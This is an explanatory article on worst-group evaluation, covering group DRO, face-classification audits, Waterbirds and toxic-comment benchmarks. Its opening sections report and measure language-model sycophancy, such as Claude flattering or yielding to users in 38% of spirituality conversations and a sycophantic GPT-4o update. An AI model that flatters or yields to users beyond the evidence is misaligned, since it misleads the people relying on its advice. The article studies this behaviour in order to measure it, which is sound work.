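# Worst-group evaluation of language model behaviour

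## What is a worst-group score, and what does it show that an average cannot?

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people wanted personal advice from Claude, the company's AI assistant, and in 38% of those about spirituality. In worst-group evaluation, the evaluator sorts test cases into groups, scores a model on each group, and reports the result for the group where the model does worst, a figure like that 38%, beside its average. The practice comes from research on fairness and robustness in machine learning, where the models were mostly classifiers, which sort images, texts or patient records into categories. Evaluators now apply it to the behaviour of language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT.

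Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or yielding to a user beyond what the evidence supports. For example, an assistant is being sycophantic if it hears one side of a quarrel and blames the absent partner. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, a single exchange with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

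Claude was sycophantic in 38% of guidance conversations about spirituality, but these had little effect on the 9% average because there were so few of them. Spirituality makes up less than 5% of guidance conversations, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The overall rate would have been about 12% at most if Claude had been sycophantic in every one of them, and would have dropped by less than two points if it had been sycophantic in none.

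### The measures

A group is a subset of test cases that the evaluator fixes in advance, for instance by topic, language or the people concerned. A domain is a group whose cases share a subject matter or setting, such as law or relationship advice. Groups can also cut across subject matter. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) sorts versions of the same question by language, framing, and signs of how much the asker knows about finance or health. On its consumer-finance questions, answers to the worst group scored clearly below the average.

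Once every group has a score, an evaluator can summarise the scores in several ways. The average score is the mean over all test cases, so groups with more cases count for more. The macro average is the mean of the group scores, so each group counts equally. The worst-group score is the lowest group score. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the macro average, the worst-group score and the best-to-worst gap, which is the highest group score minus the lowest. The best-to-worst ratio is the highest group score divided by the lowest.

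Studies of language models often report failure rates instead of success rates, in which case the worst group is the one with the highest rate. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested language models as tutors and found sycophancy in 17.5% of chemistry cases and 10.4% of biology cases, the highest and lowest rates among its subjects. Chemistry is therefore the worst group, with a rate 7.1 percentage points higher than biology's, or about 1.7 times as high.

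Ratios need care because they depend on whether one counts successes or failures. If a model behaves well in 95% of cases in its best domain and 50% in its worst, the ratio of success rates is 1.9, but the ratio of failure rates, 50% to 5%, is 10. The gap is 45 percentage points either way.

A model that is equally bad for every group has no gap between groups, so a small gap does not show that a system is good. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) compares two families of speech-recognition models, Whisper and Seamless, over 26 accents. Whisper had the lower macro-average error rate, but Seamless had the smaller gap between accents. Neither figure gives the error rate for the worst accent, which a speaker with an unusual accent would want to know.

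Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey work on fitting models to people who disagree with one another in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write that none of these ways of averaging is always correct, and that the choice should depend on what the evaluator claims. That seems right. An evaluator needs the average to claim that most of today's conversations go well, but needs the worst-group score to claim that the assistant is safe to use for any of the listed purposes. Even an excellent average does not support the second claim.

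All of these figures depend on grades, which often come from another language model, called a model judge. In the guidance study, Anthropic graded the conversations with its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. Staff checked a small subset by hand, and the company warns that the judge may have misclassified some conversations. A judge may also make more errors on some groups than on others. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, disagreement between judges was 15.2% in economics and 8.6% in biology. Economics also had nearly the highest sycophancy rate, so some of the apparent difference between subjects may come from the grading rather than the tutoring.

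### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose that an assistant's traffic falls into three domains, and that two candidate assistants behave as follows.

| Domain | Share of traffic now | Share of traffic later | A behaves well | B behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 40% | 95% | 92% |
| Second | 15% | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Third | 5% | 40% | 50% | 92% |

With today's traffic, A's average is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.05 × 50% = 92%. B's average is also 92%, so the average alone gives no reason to prefer either. The macro averages differ, at about 78% for A and 92% for B, and the worst-group scores differ more, at 50% for A and 92% for B.

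If the traffic shifts to the shares in the third column, A's average falls to 0.40 × 95 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.40 × 50 = 76%, while B's stays at 92%. Neither assistant has changed. A's average fell because it depends on the mix of users as well as on how A behaves.

A is still the better assistant in some circumstances. If the third domain disappeared and the other two kept their present proportions, A would average about 94% and beat B. A's average falls by about 4.4 points for each further ten percentage points of traffic that the third domain takes from the other two in proportion to their present size. Choosing A therefore relies on the third domain staying small.

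Researchers call this kind of change a group shift. Each group becomes more or less common, while behaviour inside it stays the same. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) defines the term this way, and *ProME* (2026) calls the same thing subpopulation shift.

Real assistants often see shifts like this, though not always as large. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more requests for emotional support and medical information. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An eightfold rise would take the third domain from 5% to 40%, but a topic that started at 0.5% would reach only 4%. Use also changes more slowly. In the March edition, Anthropic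 (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between two sampling periods, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. For ChatGPT, the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that writing requests fell from 36% to 24% of messages, while requests for information grew from 14% to 24%.

Real models can also have profiles like A's. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models in conversations of several turns and sorted the cases by what the benchmark calls mechanisms. One model, GLM-4-9B, had an overall mean of 0.61 but a mean of −0.85 on its two weakest mechanisms. Across all 13 models, the median gap between these two means was 0.73 points. The strict worst-group score uses only the weakest mechanism, so it would be equal to or lower than the mean of the two weakest.

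In these cases a bad group lowers the average a little, but it may not affect the overall score at all if the evaluator pools the groups before comparing the model's answers with people's. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two equally large groups of people who answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes, in the other 20%, and a model meant to reproduce their answers swaps the two percentages. Half of the pooled population says yes, and so does half of the model's output. The pooled error is therefore zero, although the model is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

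### Why no mixture of the groups can score lower

What happened to A holds in general, and the proof is short. Let the groups have scores s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, and let m be the lowest of them. A mixture gives each group a share of the traffic, w₁, w₂, …, wₖ, where no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. The average score under that mixture is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ.

If we replace every score in this sum with m, no term becomes larger, because no score is below m. The new sum is m × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ), which equals m because the weights sum to 1. The average under any mixture is therefore at least m, and it equals m when all the weight is on the group with the lowest score. So the worst-group score is the highest lower bound on the average that holds for every mixture of the groups.

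Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, make the same argument for losses, where higher numbers are worse. The largest expected loss over all mixtures of groups equals the largest loss of any single group. They use this result to build group DRO, a training method that minimises this largest loss. The argument has since become routine. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) applies it to predictions about patients, and *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) applies it to training under privacy constraints.

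A worst-group score is useful even though nobody expects all traffic to land in the worst domain, because each user has their own mixture of domains. If a person opens the assistant only to ask about tarot cards, their average is the score for that one domain. The worst-group score is too pessimistic as a forecast for total traffic. In the example, 40% of traffic in the third domain brought A down to 76%, still far above the floor of 50%.

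The average limits how often a large group can fail, but it gives small groups little or no protection. If a model fails in 8% of cases overall, a group with 20% of the traffic can fail in at most 40% of its cases, because 40% of 20% is 8%. A group with 5% of the traffic could fail every time and still account for only 5 of the 8 percentage points. In general, any group whose share of the traffic is no larger than the overall failure rate could fail in every case, so a separate score is most useful for small groups.

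### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that future traffic is a mixture of the listed groups. Suppose that a tenth of B's traffic is now in a language that nobody tested, and that B behaves well in 30% of those conversations. Its average falls to 0.90 × 92 + 0.10 × 30, or 85.8%, which is below the supposed floor of 92%. Similarly, the minimum score across a set of tests can look good when the tests miss a bad behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, and afterwards wrote that its offline evaluations, including those on behaviour, "generally looked good".

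Overlapping groups cause a different problem. A legal question in Spanish belongs to both the law group and the Spanish group, and counting it in both makes the shares add up to more than 1. Wu and Bodhwani point out that the mixture formula does not apply to such groups as it stands. The evaluator can still report the lowest score among them, but must divide the cases into groups that do not overlap, such as Spanish law and Spanish medicine, before treating the lowest score as a floor for all traffic.

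The proof also assumes that the score inside each group stays the same, which may be the harder condition to meet. In the guidance study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of the others. Suppose a domain has those two rates. If users push back in 20% of its conversations, its overall sycophancy rate is 10.8%. If that share rises to 60%, the overall rate rises to 14.4%. A worst-group score measured before the change would then be out of date, even if the domain's share of traffic stayed the same.

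Konti and colleagues show the same weakness with census data. They trained classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with groups defined by race and income, and then changed how educated the people in the test data were. Education was not used to define the groups. A classifier trained with group DRO to protect its worst group reached 56% accuracy on that group under the data's natural mix of education, but around 40 to 45% when the researchers varied the mix.

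Sometimes the evaluator can fix this by splitting each domain into conversations with and without pushback. If nothing else changes within these smaller groups, a rise in pushback changes only their proportions, and the worst-group score is again a floor on the average. But the floor applies to true scores, and the evaluator has only estimates, which become less certain because splitting leaves fewer test cases in each group.

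### Uneven behaviour and uneven remedies

Developers who find that a behaviour is not uniform, for example that a model is more sycophantic on one subject than on another, will usually try a mitigation. This is a change in training, prompting or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that is intended to reduce the unwanted behaviour. Whether the mitigation works uniformly is a separate question from whether the behaviour was uniform. Anthropic, for instance, trained newer models on invented relationship conversations and saw less sycophancy in all guidance domains, though it does not claim to know how much of the improvement came from that training.

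In a hypothetical example, a model is sycophantic in 10% of conversations in a domain with four-fifths of the traffic and in 40% in a domain with the remaining fifth, for an average of 16%. One mitigation halves both rates, to 5% and 20%, which lowers the average to 8% but leaves the ratio between the domains at four to one. Another mitigation brings both rates to 15%. The average improves slightly, to 15%, and the worst-group rate falls from 40% to 15%, lower than the 20% achieved by halving. Yet sycophancy has risen by half in the domain with most of the traffic. Neither the average nor the worst-group rate shows this increase, because it occurred in a domain that was not the worst before. To find it, the evaluator has to compute the change in each domain separately and look for the domain that improved least or got worse.

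## What did fairness and robustness research find by measuring the worst group?

Researchers compared error rates across groups in systems that classify faces, photographs and online comments before evaluators compared a chat assistant's behaviour across domains. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. The services had overall error rates between 6% and 12%, but their error rates for women with darker skin were between 21% and 35%.

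### Faces of parliamentarians

Earlier test sets contained too few darker-skinned women for such failures to have much effect on overall accuracy. In IJB-A, a benchmark from a US government institute, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A service that misclassified every one of those women could still have classified 95% of the people correctly.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced benchmark from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because skin colour differs widely between the countries. A dermatologist placed each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, and combined this split with gender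 to get four groups, each with 21% to 30% of the faces. The error rates in 2017 were as follows.

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall error rate depends on the mix of people in the benchmark. If the error rate of IBM's service stayed the same for each group but the benchmark had the same mix of people as IJB-A, the service's overall error rate would be about 5% instead of 12%.

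Splitting the faces by one characteristic at a time would also have understated the problem. IBM's service misclassified 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all people with darker skin, but 34.7% of women with darker skin. Face++ made hardly any errors on darker-skinned men, so its combined rate for darker skin, 16.5%, was well above the rate for those men and well below the rate for darker-skinned women.

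The European photographs tended to have higher resolution and steadier poses than the African ones, which might have explained the results. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South African members, whose photographs were comparable in resolution to the European ones. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The rates for darker-skinned women were 36.0% with Face++ and 33.1% with IBM. Differences in picture quality between countries cannot explain most of the gap. The cause may still not be skin colour itself. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial proportions, or with ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data, which the companies had not described.

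### When badly served users leave

*Gender Shades* measured the services at one moment, while *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied what happens when a company keeps retraining a system on data from the users who remain. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. A small group contributes little to this average, so it can end up with a high loss. If its members then stop using the system, the next round of training data contains even fewer of them.

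Their model of this process tracks the expected number of users in each group:

users next round = users this round × share who stay + new users.

The share who stay falls as the group's loss rises, so minimising average loss can be unstable. Suppose a system must pick one number between −1 and 1. One group of users wants −1, the other wants 1, and each user's loss is the distance between the number they want and the number they get. If the system picks 0, everyone has a loss of 1. While the groups are equally large, every choice between −1 and 1 gives the same average loss. If the first group becomes slightly larger, picking −1 gives the lowest average, and the second group's loss rises to 2. More of its members then leave, which increases the advantage of −1 on average loss. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an even split is unstable in this example, regardless of how users' decisions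 to stay depend on their losses.

They also simulated a classifier for two groups that started at the same size and received the same number of new users. A single rule could serve both groups well, and ERM learned it at first. But chance differences in accuracy made one group slightly smaller, and in most runs accuracy on the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy was distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst distribution in a stated set. A distribution is a way of weighting the possible cases. They used the set of all distributions within a certain distance of the real data, measured by the chi-squared divergence. If the set is wide enough, it contains the distribution in which every case comes from the minority. The minority's loss then can't exceed the worst loss over the set, so reducing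 that worst loss lowers the upper bound on the minority's loss.

This works without group labels. The developer needs only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. A radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough for a group whose share of the data is α, so a 20% share requires (5 − 1)² = 16. During training, the method ignores every example with a loss below some threshold η and minimises the average of the squared excess, max(loss − η, 0)², over all examples. The worst-served users have the largest excess, so they count most. When one group in the number-picking example has 10% of the users, ERM picks roughly the majority's number, while DRO picks one close to 0. In the simulated classifier, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%.

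Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO on an autocomplete system, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked paid online workers to retype tweets with the system's help, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it. They fed 1,000 of these responses into the model of user numbers and estimated that DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%, with a slight fall for Standard American English. The experiment is limited evidence about real users, because nobody used the system over many rounds and the researchers assigned workers to a dialect instead of recruiting people who wrote in it.

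The ceiling can also be far above the minority's true loss. The worst distribution may consist of hard cases scattered among well-served users, and training may then concentrate on those cases. Corrupted or malicious data can also look like a badly served minority. For these reasons, Hashimoto and colleagues advise against the method for decisions on loans, criminal justice or admissions, where particular groups need protection. A developer who knows which groups matter can minimise their losses directly.

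### Birds, hair colour and the word "never"

Sagawa and colleagues took that approach on three datasets to study models that rely on spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a pattern that gives the right answer for most training examples but fails for others, because it is not what makes the answer right.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The model has to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A model that looked only at the background would be right for 95% of the 4,795 training pictures but wrong for all 56 that show a waterbird on land.

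In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 pictures show blond men, so a model can use signs of gender as a clue to hair colour. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so these words predict a contradiction. They mislead the model in a case like "Everyone got home safely" and "Nobody was hurt", where the second sentence follows from the first. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples have such a word in a second sentence that follows from the first.

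In each dataset, Sagawa and colleagues formed one group for every combination of the correct label and the misleading attribute. Two kinds of bird on two backgrounds give four groups, and so do two hair colours and two genders. Three relations between sentences, with or without a negation word, give six. This separates the cases where relying on the misleading attribute works from those where it fails. If birds were grouped by background alone, the land group would contain mostly landbirds, and a model that relied on the background would do well on it.

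The table shows accuracy on new test data. "Full training" means the researchers trained the model until it fitted the training data almost perfectly. "Early stopping" means they ended training after one to three passes through the data.

| Training | Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, full training | Average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| ERM, full training | Worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
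| Group DRO, full training | Worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, early stopping | Worst group | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | Average | 93.2% | 91.8% | 81.4% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | Worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With ordinary training, the CelebA model was right about 94.8% of faces, but on its worst group it did worse than a coin toss.

### How group DRO works

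Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ) be the average training losses of the m groups. Group DRO chooses θ to

minimise max{L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)}.

As the proof in the previous section implies, this is the same as minimising the average loss under the worst mixture of the groups. The algorithm searches for the model and for that mixture together. It keeps a weight q for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats these steps:

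1. Draw a group at random, with every group equally likely, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × ℓ), where η is now a small step size, and divide all the weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

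Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, η is 0.1, and the losses stay at 2 and 0.5. After drawing each group ten times, the algorithm has multiplied the first weight by e², or about 7.4, and the second by e^0.5, or about 1.6. Rescaling makes the weights 0.82 and 0.18. If two examples would change the model equally at equal weights, the one from the first group now changes it more than four times as much as the one from the second. If the first group's loss later falls below the second's, the second group's weight starts to rise.

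An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found this unstable in some settings, and instead changed the weight on each group gradually. They proved that their version approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, which means roughly that it has a single valley. Neural network losses are not convex, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental. The algorithm needs group labels during training, but the finished model does not.

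### Why it failed at first

With full training, group DRO did not change worst-group accuracy on CelebA and barely changed it on MultiNLI. Large neural networks can fit practically every training example, including the rare ones, and after ERM even the worst group had a training accuracy of at least 99.9%. Every group's training loss was therefore close to zero, so group DRO, which minimizes the largest of these losses, had little left to improve. The failure appeared only on new data. The model classified the 56 waterbirds on land in its training set correctly, but what it learned did not carry over to other waterbirds on land. Group DRO did help on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even with full training.

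Sagawa and colleagues therefore used regularisation to stop the models from fitting the training data perfectly. One method was early stopping, which for the image models meant one pass through the data instead of 50 or 300. Another was a penalty on large parameters, which they made at least a thousand times stronger than usual. A model that can't fit every training example must make some errors, and the training objective determines which groups they fall on. Under ERM, they fell on the rare groups. With early stopping, ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 6.7%, although its average accuracy was still 93.8%. Group DRO kept the worst group's training loss low, and this benefit carried over to the test data because a regularised model performs more similarly on training data and new data.

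Strong penalties did almost as well as early stopping on the image datasets, giving worst-group accuracies of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, but they did not help on MultiNLI. The improvement therefore came from combining group DRO with a form of regularisation that suited each dataset. Average accuracy was lower than with fully trained ERM, by about 4 percentage points on Waterbirds, 3 on CelebA and 1 on MultiNLI.

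### Correcting for group size

Small groups still tended to do worse on new data than on training data. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding a term to each group's training loss before picking the largest:

minimise max{Lᵍ(θ) + C/√nᵍ} over all groups g,

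where nᵍ is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the developer tunes. A group with a hundred times as many examples gets a tenth of the addition. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the addition with C = 2 is 2/√56, or about 0.27. Training has to push their loss that much lower before they stop counting as the worst group.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where generalization differed less between groups, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. The adjustment overcorrects when C is too high. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, it improved performance on the smaller groups but worsened it on the larger ones.

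A simpler remedy for unequal group sizes is to show the model every group equally often. After a wider search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues got worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA with this method, against 91.4% and 88.9% with group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling sets the weights by group size alone, but some small groups are easier to learn than others. Other fixed weights may not do better. Sagawa and colleagues constructed a non-convex example in which the best model has a worst-group loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-group loss of 1.0.

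Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy even when the groups it trained on were not exactly right. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers withheld the gender labels and instead supplied a label for lipstick and four irrelevant ones, such as glasses and smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups achieved 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM.

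For the Waterbirds results, Sagawa and colleagues chose settings such as the strength of the penalty using validation data with far more balanced groups than the training data. They expect that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data, as is often the case in practice.

### From birds to online comments

Waterbirds is artificial, and the researchers decided how strong its shortcut would be. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with differences that arise in real use, for example between hospitals, world regions or product reviewers. The official score for several of them is the worst group's score. One such dataset, CivilComments, tests whether a classifier can recognise toxic comments on news articles and other online texts.

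The comments come from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit. They had crowdworkers mark which comments refer to particular identities, and proposed several measures of how a classifier's scores differ between those comments and others. After discussing the change with Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, Koh and colleagues replaced a complicated combination of such measures with worst-group accuracy. It was simpler, and it did not assume that a site could set a separate threshold for each identity when deciding which comments to flag.

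Koh and colleagues formed 16 groups by pairing each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) with each of two labels, toxic and non-toxic. A comment's groups depend on the identities it mentions, regardless of who wrote it. Some comments mention several identities, so the groups overlap. Many mention none and belong to no group, so the lowest group accuracy is not a lower bound on accuracy across all comments.

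An ERM classifier had an average accuracy of 92.2% and a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, with an average of 89.9%. Toxic comments are a minority, and the ERM classifier missed many of them. When Koh and colleagues trained on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose to 69.2%, so much of group DRO's improvement had little to do with identities. The remaining 0.8 points are less than the variation between training runs, so the result does not show that group DRO was better than this simpler method.

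The scores for individual groups show why the split by label is necessary. In models that used group DRO only to balance toxic and non-toxic comments, accuracy on non-toxic comments was 92.6% for those that mentioned Christians and 72.2% for those that mentioned Black people, so the models wrongly flagged about 7% and 28% of them as toxic. On toxic comments, accuracy was lower for those that mentioned Christians (69.2%) than for those that mentioned Black people (79.6%). When toxic and non-toxic comments are combined using the group sizes in the test data, accuracy on comments that mention Christians is about 90%, the highest for any of the eight identities, even though toxic comments that mention Christians have the lowest accuracy of all 16 groups.

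On the other datasets in *WILDS*, group DRO did no better than ERM and sometimes did worse. In one of them, a model identifies how people use land from satellite photographs and is scored on its accuracy in the world region where it does worst. ERM reached 32.3% and group DRO 30.8%. Group DRO guards only against changes in the mix of regions, but the test photographs were also several years newer than the training photographs.

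Koh and colleagues also note that some groups in CivilComments may be harder than others for any classifier, for instance because people disagree more about whether comments on a certain identity are toxic. The training data contained too few examples to estimate how well a model trained on each group alone could do, so part of the gap between 92.2% and 56.0% may come from the comments and their labels. The score also gives equal weight to flagging a harmless comment and missing a toxic one, though a site's moderators may consider one error more serious than the other.

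The list of groups depended on how much data there was. Koh and colleagues merged smaller identities, such as Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist, into "other religions", and dropped psychiatric or mental illness because it had too few comments for an accurate estimate. For the same reason, they did not score comments that mention two identities together, although *Gender Shades* found the highest error rates in a combined group, darker-skinned women.

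## How should the groups be chosen?

A worst-group score depends on the list of groups as well as on the model. For example, the score for "other religions" in CivilComments can't show whether a classifier does much worse on comments about Jewish people than on comments about Hindus or Buddhists.

Suppose an evaluator splits a group with score s into two parts that do not overlap. If the parts hold shares v and 1 − v of the group's cases and have scores a and b, then

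s = va + (1 − v)b.

When a group's score is an average of its parts' scores, at least one part scores no higher than the whole group. Splitting a group therefore lowers the worst-group score or leaves it unchanged, and merging groups that do not overlap raises it or leaves it unchanged.

For example, if an assistant behaves well in 75% of conversations about law and 80% of those about relationships, its worst-group score is 75%. Within the relationship group, it might behave well in 90% of conversations where the user accepts the advice, which make up three-quarters of the group, and 50% of those where the user pushes back. Splitting the relationship group this way would then lower the worst-group score to 50%. If the two parts instead scored 81% and 77%, the worst-group score would stay at 75% because law would still be the worst group.

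The worst-group score equals the average if all cases are in one group, and drops to 0% after a single failure if each case is its own group. Worst-group scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same list of groups. A developer could raise the score by merging the weakest group with a stronger one, without changing the model.

### What each way of grouping can reveal

An evaluator of a chat assistant can sort the same conversations in several ways, and each exposes some failures and hides others.

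| Groups by | A failure it can expose | A failure it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | More flattery about spirituality than about law | Worse answers in Spanish on every topic |
| Language | Good behaviour in English that does not carry over to Spanish | More flattery on one topic in every language |
| User | Worse answers for people who write in a dialect or know little about the subject | Unfair treatment of people the user asks about |
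| Person discussed | Harsher judgments of texts that mention Black people | Worse answers for Black users |
| Attribute combined with correct answer | Reliance on a clue that is usually right | Failures unrelated to that clue |

Groups defined by who the user is are easy to confuse with groups defined by who is being discussed, because both may have the same names. The "Muslim" groups in CivilComments contain comments that mention Muslims, so their scores don't directly measure how well a classifier serves Muslim users.

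Grouping cases by an attribute combined with the correct answer is useful for detecting sycophancy. Suppose a test has users state a belief and ask whether it is true, and half of the beliefs on each topic are true. An assistant that always agrees and one that always disagrees would both score 50% on every topic, so grouping by topic can't distinguish them. If the evaluator instead groups cases by whether the user is right, the assistant that always agrees scores 100% when the user is right and 0% when the user is wrong, and the other assistant scores the reverse.

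Examining combinations of attributes can reveal more than examining each attribute alone, as *Gender Shades* found for darker-skinned women. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) found that the errors of a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, varied much more between combinations of age and race than by age or race alone. A model that classifies satellite photographs had similar accuracy across regions and across years, but its accuracy differed substantially between combinations of region and year.

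The number of intersections grows quickly. Ten topics, five languages and two kinds of user make 100 groups, so a test of 2,000 conversations would have 20 in each on average, and fewer in the rare ones.

### Wrong group labels

Some cases will end up in the wrong group, for instance because a model judge misread the topic or an annotator guessed the user's background. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) studied how such errors affect training that gives every group equal weight. Their groups combine the correct answer with a second attribute, as in Waterbirds, and the errors affect only the second attribute.

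Suppose there are two possible answers and two values of the attribute, which makes two rare groups, each with a share π of the data, and two common groups, each with a share of 1/2 − π. If the attribute's label is wrong with probability p, the share of the data labelled as a given rare group is

(1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π).

With π = 2% and p = 10%, the share of cases labelled as belonging to the rare group is 1.8% + 4.8% = 6.6%. Only 27% of these cases actually belong to it, because a small error rate in a large group produces many wrong labels. Training then gives extra weight mostly to the wrong cases. For a simplified classifier, Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily as p rises. At p = 50%, the label carries no information and this kind of training no longer has an advantage over ordinary training.

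They also retrained the last layer of neural networks on five datasets with up to 20% of the attribute labels wrong. On MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, methods that relied on group labels did barely better than ordinary retraining once 10% of the labels were wrong. On Waterbirds and CivilComments the errors made little difference, because the attribute was already fairly balanced in the data used for retraining.

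Wrong group labels in the test data also distort the measurement. If a model is right in 50% of the rare group's cases and 95% of the common group's, an evaluator using the labels from the example above would measure about 83% accuracy for the rare group. Random labelling errors usually make worst-group accuracy look higher than it is, because they mix in cases from groups where the model does well.

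### A gap between groups may have another cause

When a model does worse for one group, training it with more weight on that group can fail to help. Researchers found that a model for diagnosing chest X-rays worked better for one sex, but balancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that men's and women's X-rays differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease. In test data balanced for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

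In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of celebrities and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, the misleading attribute was a pacemaker, and the second attribute was the patient's sex. In the training data, the pacemaker predicted the diagnosis correctly in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, all eight combinations of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex were equally common, so the pacemaker did not help predict the diagnosis.

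The researchers trained 306 models, using ordinary training and four mitigation methods. They varied the groups given to the methods but kept the evaluation groups the same. The table gives results for the second attribute (sex, in the X-ray version), averaged over group DRO and a method that samples all groups equally.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse group | Gap between the groups |
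|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and correct answer | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Misleading attribute and correct answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and correct answer | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

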